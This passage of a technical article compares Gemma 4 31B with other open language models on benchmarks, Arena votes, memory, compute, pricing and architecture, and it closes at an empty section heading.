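The test with thinking off also helps to show how much of the improvement over Gemma 3 comes from thinking mode, which can't be determined from Google's mathematics and coding benchmarks. Gemma 3 27B scored 10 on the index, while Gemma 4 31B scored 32 without thinking and 39 with it. The newer model therefore gained 22 points without thinking and another 7 with it. The split could be quite different on a single test such as AIME.

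### Facts and guesses

AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions in many technical fields. A right answer adds to the model's score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and declining to answer counts as zero. The 31B's score of −45 means that its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 45 percentage points. It therefore answered at most 27.5% of the questions correctly, because 27.5% right and 72.5% wrong add up to 100%.

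Artificial Analysis links low scores on this test to small model size. Qwen's results fit that pattern, with −30 for the 397-billion-parameter model and −42 for the 27B. But Gemma's E4B scored −20 and its E2B −24, both much better than the 31B. These tiny models probably score higher because they decline more of the questions they can't answer, not because they store more facts.

Willingness to guess affects large models' scores too. GLM-5 scored −1, while its smaller predecessor, GLM-4.7, scored −36. Artificial Analysis found in February that GLM-5 had improved mainly by declining to answer more often. Training the 31B to say "I don't know" might therefore reduce some of its deficit without making the model larger.

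### Third on Arena, ninth at best on the index

Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5 50 points on version 4.0 of its index, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists Kimi K2.5 at 47 that month. The next table compares the index scores with the Arena scores from around the release. The Arena score for GLM-4.7 is based on the assumption that it was the missing model in fifth place.

| Model | Arena score at release | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
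|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1456 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1450 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1442 to 1450 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1442 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1416 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1404 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1365 | 10 |

MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 also scored 42, so a total of eight older open models scored higher than Gemma 4 31B. Gemma was practically level with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on Arena, but 11 and 8 points behind them on the index.

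The 31B's 39 points were still a strong result for its size, equal to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 at its low effort setting. The two models had different strengths, though. Gemma was ahead on HLE (23% against 18%) and Terminal-Bench Hard (36% against 27%), while GPT-5 did far better on AA-Omniscience (−10 against −45).

Index scores from different versions can't be combined like this. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gave the model a score of 4, although the model hadn't changed. The company had replaced most of the tests with harder ones, and the median for comparable models was only 10. Smaller updates can mislead as well. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 11 points ahead of GLM-5.1 on version 4.1. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that version, which means that GLM-5.1 had dropped to 40 from the 51 it scored on version 4.0.

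### Why the order of Gemma and Qwen reverses

On Arena, the 31B leads Qwen3.5-27B by 47 points, or about 57 wins in 100, but on the index it is three points behind.

The agents category explains much of Qwen's advantage on the index. Most Arena conversations are only a question or two long, so a model loses few votes for being bad at multi-step tasks such as helping a phone company's customers. Without the agentic tests, the two models would be about level on the index, which still doesn't explain why Gemma leads on Arena.

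The same reversal is more extreme for the 26B, which is 11 points behind Qwen3.5-27B on the index but 38 points ahead on Arena. The two Gemma models differ in design and ability, but they come from the same developer and had much the same training. The most likely explanation is that voters prefer the way Gemma models answer, even after style control corrects for length and formatting.

Language might contribute, because the index uses English prompts and Gemma did better than Qwen on Google's multilingual benchmark, but it can't be the main cause. In the early Arena data that Chiang and colleagues described, about 23% of conversations were in languages other than English. If the two models were equal in English, Gemma would have to win 79% of the battles in other languages to reach 57% overall. That would be a lead of about 230 points, which is hard to believe for two models with similar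 multilingual scores.

Arena's voters might also be rewarding confident mistakes. This can't explain much of the 31B's lead over Qwen, whose score for factual recall is almost as bad, but it may explain how the 31B kept up with GLM-5. The two are 44 points apart on AA-Omniscience, yet voters would prefer GLM-5 only about 51 times in 100. This is probably partly because everyday prompts rarely need obscure facts and partly because voters don't notice when a model makes them up.

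The index can't show whether Google tuned Gemma to Arena's prompts or simply made a model that is pleasant to talk to.

### The argument over votes and benchmarks

People argued about the discrepancy on release day. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and posts as antirez, called Google's use of the Arena score "very misleading" in jeffmcjunkin's Hacker News thread. He thought the benchmarks, most of which favoured Qwen3.5-27B, were "obviously what matters".

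The user nabakin, who defended Arena as somewhat harder to fake, agreed that Google shouldn't have focused so heavily on one metric. Another user, moffkalast, thought Arena was easier to game, since "nobody checks if the facts are correct or not". After very brief use, BoorishBears called Gemma's reasoning "in a league well above any Qwen model".

Raschka thought Arena scores can be gamed and favour a pleasing style. Raschka also called the benchmark comparison with Qwen3.5-27B rough, because the figures come from the two models' makers rather than from one independent test.

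Artificial Analysis provided that test a few days later, and the results partly support both sides. Sanfilippo was right that Arena's chart didn't show a real weakness, but the weakness was in agentic work, not "most benchmarks". On the non-agentic tests the two models are close, and Gemma is slightly ahead in coding.

The suspicion that Qwen's scores are inflated has little support. If Alibaba had trained the model on public test questions, we would expect it to do unusually well on an old public test such as GPQA and worse on new or private ones. Instead, the two models tie on GPQA, and Qwen is slightly ahead on AA-Omniscience, which uses private questions. This evidence is not conclusive, because Google could also have gained from public questions, and the tie on GPQA would then hide both effects.

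Nabakin also wished for good private benchmarks covering many models. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since moved the Intelligence Index in that direction, raising the weight of private test material in September to 40%, twice its share in version 4.1. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes, so readers have to trust the tester.

### Arena's boards for code and images

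The 31B also did well on some of Arena's boards for particular kinds of work. It scored 1498 on the coding board on 14 May 2026. Its exact rank can't be determined from Arena's chart for that day, which includes only models that no cheaper model outscores. Five open models on the chart are ahead of the 31B, so it was sixth among open models at best.

| Open model on Arena's coding board, 14 May | Score | Expected wins in 100 against the 31B |
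|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1527 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1519 | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1517 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | 1506 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 1500 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1498 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1390 | 35 |

Four of the five leaders appear to be newer than Gemma 4. The exception is Kimi K2.5 Instant, a version of Kimi K2.5 that answers without thinking, and its eight-point lead over the 31B is too small to count as a real difference. The chart gives no confidence intervals. Unless the 31B had collected far more votes by the time of the chart, its interval must be wider than the ±9 it had on the full text board at release, because only some of those votes concern code.

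By 22 November, the 31B was ahead of GLM-5 on Arena's board for software and IT prompts but behind it on the full text board. The ranks below are from these two boards, each with 427 open and closed models.

| Model | Rank on all text prompts | Rank on software and IT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 76 |
| GLM-4.7 | 104 | 109 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 107 | 108 |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | 121 | 82 |
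| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Thinking | 129 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 227 | 230 |

The software board uses about a third of all text votes. If the 31B received the usual share of them, its margin of error there is about ±14, compared with ±8 for all its votes. A gap of 12 places in a crowded part of the table could easily fall within that margin. So the 31B probably kept its standing on software questions, but the ranks don't show that it had become better than GLM-5. On a narrower board with a tenth of the votes, its margin would be about ±25.

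The 31B ranked even higher for questions about images. On 7 May, Arena (2026) announced that it was second among open models on the Vision board and 20th overall, with the 26B fourth and 26th. However, it had fewer strong rivals there, because GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 take only text. The announcement gave ranks without scores or intervals, so it is unclear how secure second place was.

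Web development may be an exception. On Code Arena, where visitors compare websites and apps built by models, GLM-5 was the top open model in February with 1449 points, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and Kimi K2.5 had 1447. 0dev's *Qwen 3.8 27B Outperforms Gemma 4 31B on Code Arena Benchmark* ranked the 31B 80th and the newer Qwen 3.8 27B 9th. This is weak evidence because 0dev gives only ranks, but it fits the other results. Building a working site takes many steps, and visitors can immediately see when a button doesn't work.

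### Other outside tests

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) provides the best evidence against a general weakness in agentic work. It tests whether a model can find out why a large computer system has failed. The model has up to 100 turns to search a snapshot of the system's alerts, logs and measurements from a command line and list the components that caused the failure. Each model attempts each of the 59 tasks three times.

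A model that misses any real cause gets zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed components that are real causes, so two right and two wrong would earn 50%.

In results from 27 May, the 31B scored 37%, close to the two best open models, GLM-5.1 (40%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (38%). Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 30%, although it was 18 points ahead of the 31B on the Intelligence Index in April. With 59 tasks, the margin of error on the 31B's score could be as large as ±12 points, so its place among these models is uncertain, though it was clearly able to do this kind of work.

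The scoring may suit Gemma. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigate for too long tend to add false causes to their lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average, and Gemma 4 31B took 58. A model that stops early has an advantage here that it wouldn't have in, say, a long programming job. Agentic tasks differ enough that the same model can be near the top in one and far behind in another.

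The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks into one rating for 1,064 models. On 23 April, its ranking was much closer to the Intelligence Index's than to Arena's.

| Model, with thinking on | Pooled rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1896 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1871 | 59 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1856 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1855 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1835 | 81 |
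| Qwen3.5-27B | 1811 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1785 | 117 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1710 | 197 |

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Digest's pool includes Artificial Analysis's results. The Digest also lists some models more than once under slightly different names. GLM-5 appears as "Reasoning" with 1896 points and as "Thinking" with about 1755, presumably because different benchmarks label it differently. Since two entries for what seems to be the same model differ by about 140 points, Qwen's 26-point lead over Gemma is hard to treat as meaningful.

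Tests on new programming tasks avoid the problem of memorised answers. SWE-rebench takes recent problems from real software projects and checks whether a model's changes pass the project's tests. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that in the February round of 57 tasks, GLM-5 solved 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 60.9% and Qwen3.5-397B 59.9%. These three large models were nearly equal on the new tasks, with a gap of less than two problems between first and last. Gemma 4 came out too late for that round.

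### Testing the model on one's own tasks

Another user in jeffmcjunkin's thread, azinman2, recommended that people test models on their own use case, having found the results surprising. For someone choosing between the 31B and a rival, this is better evidence than any ranking, provided that the test is fair. A simple version takes an afternoon or two:

1. Collect prompts from real work and write down what a good answer must contain before looking at any answers. Keep a few prompts aside for setting up the models, and don't count those.
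2. Give both models the same instructions, tools and token limit. Use the same level of quantisation, and turn thinking on for both or off for both. The settings that control randomness should be the ones recommended for each model. For Gemma 4, danielhanchen, who publishes quantised versions, listed a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.
3. Check the set-up with the spare prompts. GistNoesis tried the 26B in place of a Qwen model in some custom agents and found that it ignored the rules in the prompt, but hadn't checked whether thinking was really on. A failure like that may come from the set-up, or from instructions that someone wrote with another model in mind.
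4. Have a script remove the models' names and their written-out reasoning, and put the two answers in random order for each prompt. The judge then picks the better answer or calls a tie.
5. Reveal the names only after judging everything, then count the wins and leave out the ties.

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. The table shows how many decided comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 95% confidence level.

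| True share of wins for the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 30 |
| 65% | About 85 |
| 57% (the 31B against Qwen3.5-27B on Arena) | About 400 |
| 51% (GLM-5 against the 31B on Arena) | About 19,600 |

Thirty prompts are enough to notice that one model is much better for a particular job. If 100 comparisons don't produce a clear winner, the difference is probably too small to matter much, and users can choose based on speed or memory.

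Tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, don't need a judge. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that in 50 tasks, Gemma alone solves nine and Qwen alone solves four. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so this result would not clearly show that Gemma is better. Running every task three times, as Artificial Analysis and IBM do, shows how much of the difference comes from luck in a single attempt, but it doesn't replace testing on more tasks.

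## Comparing model sizes fairly

Google's "20x" claim compares models by total parameters. But Gemma 4 31B does about as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and nearly twice as much as Qwen3.5-397B. Users may care more about the cost of a finished answer, which also depends on how many tokens the model writes and how efficiently the host runs it.

### Memory

A model runs quickly only if its parameters fit in the fast memory of one or more graphics cards (GPUs). Each parameter usually takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), so a billion take up 2 GB. Q4_0, a common 4-bit quantised format, rounds each parameter to one of 16 values and stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters to set the range of those values. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the 31B at 64.0 GB unquantised and 19.2 GB in Q4_0. That is 5 bits per parameter rather than 4, partly because the scaling factors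 also take up space.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at about 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | 64 GB | 19 GB | One 24 GB consumer card at 4 bits |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B | 52 GB | 16 GB | One 24 GB consumer card at 4 bits |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 800 GB | 250 GB | Two B300s at 4 bits, eight H200s at 16 bits |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 1,490 GB | 465 GB | Eight H200s at 8 bits, sixteen at 16 bits |
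| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 2,000 GB | 630 GB | Eight H200s at 4 bits |

The H200 and B300 are Nvidia data-centre GPUs with 141 and 275 GB of memory. The figures for Qwen come from SGLang, a program for running models on servers. Kimi's 4-bit figure comes from Shadeform's *Model Guide*. The 4-bit figure for GLM-5 comes from Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* and is for GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters. The 16-bit figures for GLM-5 and Kimi are 2 bytes times the parameter count.

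At 4 bits, the three large models need 13, 24 and 33 times as much memory as the 31B, almost the same ratios as their parameter counts. But Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 in 4-bit form, while Google's standard release of the 31B is 16-bit. In those forms, Kimi needs only about 10 times as much memory. If the 31B that Arena's voters ranked ran at 16 bits, then 10 is a fairer measure of the difference in memory between the two ranked models than 32, the ratio of their parameter counts.

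Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its weights alone. The 31B fits on a single 80 GB H100 at 16 bits, but *gemma-4-31B-it*, a set-up guide for another server program, vLLM, uses two, presumably to leave room for several conversations. For GLM-5.1, which is the same size as GLM-5, vLLM's *GLM 5.1 FP8* sets a minimum of 893 GB at 8 bits, 20% more than the weights alone.

A model also needs working memory for intermediate results, called keys and values, from every token it has read or written. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Google puts this at 1.1 GB for the 31B and 0.28 GB for the 26B, storing the results at 8 bits. The 31B can handle about 262,000 tokens, though, and The Weekly Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B* works out the 16-bit requirement at that length. Ten of the model's 60 layers keep results for the whole text, and the other 50 keep only the last 1,024 tokens:

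10 × 262,144 × 8,192 + 50 × 1,024 × 16,384 ≈ 22.3 billion bytes

That is more than the 4-bit weights take up, so running the quantised model on very long documents requires about 40 GB in total. The 26B needs a quarter as much working memory. This calculation counts keys and values separately, but Google reuses keys as values in the ten full-length layers and says this shrinks their share by 37.5%. Software that uses this would need about 14 GB of working memory for the 31B.

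### What quantisation may cost in quality

Rounding can make a model worse. To limit this, Google used quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate. Google says the resulting models perform "nearly identically" to the originals, but its documentation gives no scores to support this.

Files from other makers vary in size. Nvidia's 4-bit version of the 31B takes up 32.7 GB, which The Weekly Kaitchup calls "very conservative", while another 4-bit version takes up 20.5 GB. Nvidia's version is therefore too large for a 24 GB card, even though it is labeled 4-bit.

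Storing the working memory at 8 bits is also a compromise. SGLang warns that it may noticeably reduce Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. vLLM's guide *Kimi K2.5* reports 27% more output on AMD's MI355X GPUs and no change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, but those problems are easy for such a model and wouldn't reveal much loss of accuracy.

### Computation

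For each token, a model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025).

| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Compared with the 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | 61 billion | Same |
| GLM-5 | 40B | 80 billion | 1.3 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32B | 64 billion | 1.04 times |
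| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17B | 34 billion | 0.55 times |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3.8B | 8 billion | 0.12 times |

Gemma 4 31B uses nearly twice as much computation per token as Qwen3.5-397B, the model just below it on Google's chart. Its 20-fold advantage over the largest models applies only to memory. The computation estimate leaves out attention, the process of comparing each token with earlier ones, which can require a lot of computation in long texts and varies with each model's design.

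### Speed for one user

When a model writes for one person, its speed is usually limited by memory, because reading every active parameter for each new token takes the GPU longer than the calculation. Dividing the memory's speed by the amount of data read per token gives an upper limit on tokens per second, as the Hacker News user coder543 did for other models. An RTX 3090, a 24 GB consumer card, reads 936 GB per second. At 4 bits, it has to read 19.2 GB per token for the 31B and only 2.8 GB for the 26B, so the limits are about 49 and 334 tokens per second.

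Real speeds can be much lower. The release-day user who got about 5 tokens per second from a quantised 31B reached perhaps a tenth of the limit for such a card, possibly because part of the model was held in the computer's slower main memory.

A much larger model can even be faster on the right machine. In the Nvidia forum thread *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B run in dual spark! but I have a concern*, a user reported running the 4-bit Qwen3.5-397B on two linked desktop computers. These machines have plenty of memory but read it at only about 273 GB per second. Qwen has to read roughly 11 GB per token, so even at the speed of one machine its limit is about 25 tokens per second, compared with 14 for the 31B.

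The models' published speeds aren't directly comparable. An undated guide on AI-Radar gives about 120 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-397B at 4 bits on four B300s, but it doesn't say how many people were using the model at once.

### Speed for many users

A server can process tokens from many conversations in one batch. It reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch, so the time spent reading per token falls. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an H100 spends equal time on reading and arithmetic at a batch of about 300 tokens. In larger batches, arithmetic takes longer than reading and limits the speed.

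MoE models benefit less from small batches because different tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, the share of experts that a batch of b tokens uses would be

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. That makes s 16 for the Gemma 26B (128 experts, eight active) and about 51 for Qwen3.5-397B (512 experts, ten active), leaving out the shared expert that each model always uses.

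| Tokens in the batch | Experts read, Gemma 4 26B | Experts read, Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 23% | 8% |
| 16 | 64% | 27% |
| 64 | 98% | 72% |
| 300 | 100% | Over 99% |

At a batch of 64, the 26B reads almost as much from memory as a dense model of its total size but does only a small fraction of the arithmetic. Each expert handles only a sixteenth of the tokens, so the server needs a much larger batch before arithmetic becomes the limit.

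Epoch AI concludes that an MoE model is usually cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameters, but more expensive than one with the same active parameters. By its formula for fast answers to short prompts, Qwen3.5-397B costs as much to run as a dense model of about 109 billion parameters, 3.5 times the size of Gemma 4 31B. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI based the formula on GPT-4, which it describes as having only 16 large experts. When a server reads a long prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the cost depends on the amount of arithmetic and Qwen should be cheaper than Gemma.

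The host also chooses between serving more people and answering each person sooner. For the most output per GPU, vLLM recommends running the 31B on one or two GPUs with 256 to 512 simultaneous requests. For the shortest waits, it recommends four to eight GPUs with 8 to 16 requests. The same model can therefore cost many times more per token on a server set up for short waits.

### Drafting several tokens at once

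Google supplies a small extra model with each Gemma 4 model to speed up text generation. The one for the 31B has about 500 million parameters. It predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those before the first mistake. This method, called multi-token prediction, saves time when reading from memory limits speed, because checking five tokens then takes little longer than producing one. The answers shouldn't get worse, since the main model still checks every token.

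GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B can use the same method. vLLM's guide *GLM-5* reports an average of 2.74 tokens per pass with three guesses on one type of AMD GPU and 2.95 on another. Each figure comes from a single answer of a few hundred tokens. At 2.74 tokens per pass, the 31B's limit on the RTX 3090 would rise from 49 to about 130 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent guessing.

Dense models should gain more than MoE models from speculative decoding when serving one user. The 31B reads the same parameters whether it checks one guessed token or four. With four tokens, the 26B would read about 23% of its experts instead of 6%, which cancels much of the saving. On a busy server, speculative decoding can reduce total output for either type, because wrong guesses waste computation that other users need. According to vLLM, Qwen3.5-397B answers faster with it at low load but produces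 less total output under heavy load.

### Prices

Hosted prices show what these technical differences are worth to a customer, but they also include the seller's profit. The next table combines the prices Arena listed on 14 May 2026 with the model sizes from Google's technical report.

| Open model | Total / active parameters | Price per million tokens | Compared with the 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 744B / 40B | $3.65 | 10.7 times |
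| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000B / 32B | $3.24 | 9.5 times |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,000B / 42B | $2.50 | 7.4 times |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | 1,000B / 32B | $1.52 | 4.5 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 1,600B / 49B | $0.76 | 2.2 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B / 31B | $0.34 | Same |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Thinking | 284B / 13B | $0.22 | 0.6 times |

The 31B was much cheaper than most of the large models, which you wouldn't predict from its active parameters alone. Total size doesn't explain the prices either. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more total and active parameters than GLM-5.1 but cost about a fifth as much, and Kimi K2.6 cost twice as much as the equally large K2.5. Arena's chart has no price for GLM-5 or Qwen3.5-397B.

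The cost of an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.5-27B generated 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B, so its price per token would have to be 60% lower to cost the same for the same work.

### The square-root rule

People who discuss open models often convert an MoE model into a dense model of supposedly equal ability:

dense equivalent = √(total parameters × active parameters)

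| Model | Dense equivalent | Compared with the 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 179B | 5.8 times |
| GLM-5 | 173B | 5.6 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 82B | 2.7 times |
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 31B | Same |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10B | 0.3 times |

By this rule, the two leaders are almost six times Gemma's size, compared with 24 and 32 times when measured by memory and about the same size when measured by arithmetic. The rule sometimes works reasonably well. It treats Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as equivalent to a dense model with 35 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scores only slightly higher than the dense Qwen3.5-27B on Arena and the same on the Intelligence Index.

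But the rule fails within Google's own model family. By this rule, the 26B is equivalent to a dense model of about 10 billion parameters, so the dense 12B that Google released in June should be slightly better. In Google's results, the 26B scores higher on 13 of the 16 tests both models took, including MMLU Pro (82.6 against 77.2) and AIME (88.3 against 77.5). The 12B scores higher on Terminal Bench Hard, IFBench and the telecom part of τ²-bench. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but a buyer following the rule would still have chosen the wrong model for most tasks.

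coder543 says people invented the rule years ago and doubts that it is still relevant. It has no term for the amount of training data, and it assumes that doubling the total parameters always helps exactly as much as doubling the active ones. Experiments give little support to a fixed exchange rate of this kind.

### Experiments on dense and MoE models

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues trained more than 280 models for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) to find out when each design is better. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its active parameters, its number of experts and the amount of training data. They used the formula to find the best design for a given training budget and memory limit.

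At equal total size, an MoE model does less work per token, so the same training budget pays for more text. In a test with 1.1 billion total parameters, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model, and used 36% and 61% fewer operations per token afterwards. The best number of experts depends on the budget:

| Training budget in operations | 24 GB card | 80 GB card | 640 GB server |
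|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 experts | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

Saving computation to train on more text is worthwhile when the training budget is small. With a very large budget, the model has already seen so much text that its limited capacity matters more, and a dense model makes the fullest use of each gigabyte of memory.

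This is consistent with Google's choice for the 31B, which it designed to fit on an 80 GB card. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a dense 31B model passes 10²⁴ operations after 5.4 trillion tokens. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and Google's budget was probably also in the bottom row or beyond. But the experiments stopped at 5 billion total parameters and used only one expert per token, whereas the Gemma 26B uses eight small experts plus a shared one. The formula could be wrong for larger models with more, smaller experts.

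*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Xuyang Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the same total parameters and training computation but different shares of active parameters. Across about 200 models with 2 billion parameters and 50 with 7 billion, performance was best when about 20% of the parameters were active. At the 2-billion size, MoE models beat the dense model when the active share was between roughly 15% and 48%, but lost to it when the share was lower.

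The winning 2-billion-parameter model needed 4.6 times as much training data. Repeating data mostly preserved its advantage in loss but could reduce its knowledge. At 7 billion parameters, the best MoE model scored 32.9 on MMLU with fresh data and 24.6 with repeated data, about the score expected from guessing. A dense model with about twice the training computation scored 31.3. An MoE model that outperforms a dense model on equal hardware can therefore still do worse on factual knowledge if its developer doesn't have enough fresh text.

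The Gemma 26B uses 15% of its parameters for each token, at the edge of the range that did well in these experiments. GLM-5 uses 5.4%, Qwen3.5-397B 4.3% and Kimi K2.5 3.2%, all sparser than any model tested. If the pattern held at that scale, a dense 744B model would beat GLM-5 after the same amount of training computation. The experiments can't confirm this, but they suggest that 744 billion parameters contribute less to performance in a very sparse model than in a dense one.

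Research in 2026 still treats both total and active parameter counts as necessary. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes a consensus that one or both matter most for an MoE model's performance. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) matches dense and MoE models by active parameters and finds that adding experts increases memory use but adds almost no computation. Matching this way favours the MoE model because it doesn't count the extra capacity. Comparing total parameters, as Google's "20x" does, favours the dense model because it ignores that model's extra computation.

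### Choosing a measure

Someone with one graphics card should compare models by download size plus working memory. On a 24 GB card, both larger Gemma models fit at 4 bits with a text of 32,000 tokens, while the three large rivals are far too big. Active parameters then matter for speed. The 26B could write up to seven times as fast as the 31B, which may be more useful for simple questions than the 31B's better results.

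A model's total parameters determine the smallest server that can run it, and its active parameters largely determine the cost of serving many users. Eight H200s can hold one copy of GLM-5 at 8 bits or eight copies of Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits. With little traffic, Gemma needs only one of those GPUs, leaving seven free for other work. With heavy traffic, the cost depends more on arithmetic per token. GLM-5 does only 1.3 times as much as Gemma, and Qwen3.5-397B does about half as much, so a large host might serve Qwen more cheaply than Gemma even though Qwen is much larger. For anyone renting a model, the best measure is the price of a finished task on their own prompts.

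For fine-tuning, total parameters matter even more. Google warns that training a model takes far more memory than running it. With a common training method, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 490 GB for the 31B and 12,000 GB for GLM-5. LoRA needs much less because it trains only a small set of added parameters, but the original weights still have to fit in memory.

Dense models are also easier to train further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on eight H100s for a dense 14B model and a 30B MoE model with 3 billion active parameters. The MoE model is faster and has more potential, but the part that assigns tokens to experts can end up using only a few experts, and GRPO, a standard training method, doesn't work without changes. The dense model also saves memory because it is about half the size, an advantage that the 31B doesn't have over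 the 26B.

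## Finding what made a 31B model score this high

Gemma 4 31B's Arena score probably comes mostly from how Google trained it, and only a little from its dense design. Google has published no experiment that isolates either cause, so the evidence has to come from comparing pairs of models that are alike in some ways and different in others.

| Models compared | What they share | Main differences | Gap in Arena points |
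|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B | Maker, dense design, similar size | Training, thinking mode | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B | Dense design, similar size | Maker, training | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Maker, generation, similar total size | Dense or MoE | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-27B | Maker, generation | Size, MoE or dense | 46 |

Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B are all dense models with about 30 billion parameters, but their scores span 87 points, so density alone can't explain why the 31B is ahead of the other two. A model also doesn't have to be dense to score this high, since the 26B comes within 11 points of the 31B while using an eighth as many parameters per token.

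### Architecture

Both generations of Gemma are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Local layers reach back only 1,024 tokens, while global layers cover the whole text.

| Part | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 62 (52 local, 10 global) | 60 (50 local, 10 global) |
| Pattern | Five local layers, then one global | The same |
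| Numbers representing each token | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Feed-forward parameters | About 21.5B | About 20.8B |
| Attention parameters | About 4.1B | About 8.5B |
| Keys and values in global layers | Separate | Keys reused as values |
| Position encoding in global layers | Applied in full | Applied to a quarter of the numbers |
| Longest text | 128K tokens | 256K tokens |
| Image component | 417M | 550M |

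Attention stores a key for each token, which determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The 31B's global layers use the same numbers for both. Position encoding rotates the numbers in each key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. The global layers rotate only a quarter of these numbers, so the rest can match on content regardless of distance.

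These changes mainly help with long texts. Arena's prompts averaged 95 tokens in the early data, so a typical question and a short answer would fit inside a local layer's window, although a long thinking trace wouldn't. The 5:1 pattern can't explain the improvement, because Gemma 3 already had it. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* also found that even a 7:1 pattern barely changed how well a model predicted text.

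The attention parts did grow, however, to about 8.5 billion parameters, twice as many as in Gemma 3 27B. The 31B's layers have 29.3 billion parameters in total. Each of the 60 feed-forward parts has three matrices of 5,376 by 21,504 numbers, or about 347 million parameters, so together they account for about 20.8 billion, and the rest are for attention. The larger attention parts may have made the model better, but Google hasn't published a test of this.

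Raschka compared the two configurations on release day and still recognised the basic building block. The design had changed less than the scores, so Raschka guessed that training data and recipe accounted for much of the gain, but noted that no public ablation (an experiment that changes one part at a time) could confirm this.

The 26B supports that guess. It has only 30 layers and uses experts in place of the ordinary feed-forward parts, so it differs from the 31B far more than Gemma 3 27B does. Yet it scores 11 points below the 31B, while Gemma 3 27B scores 87 below. If architecture were the main cause, we would expect the 26B to be further behind than Gemma 3 27B.

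### Distillation and the rest of the recipe

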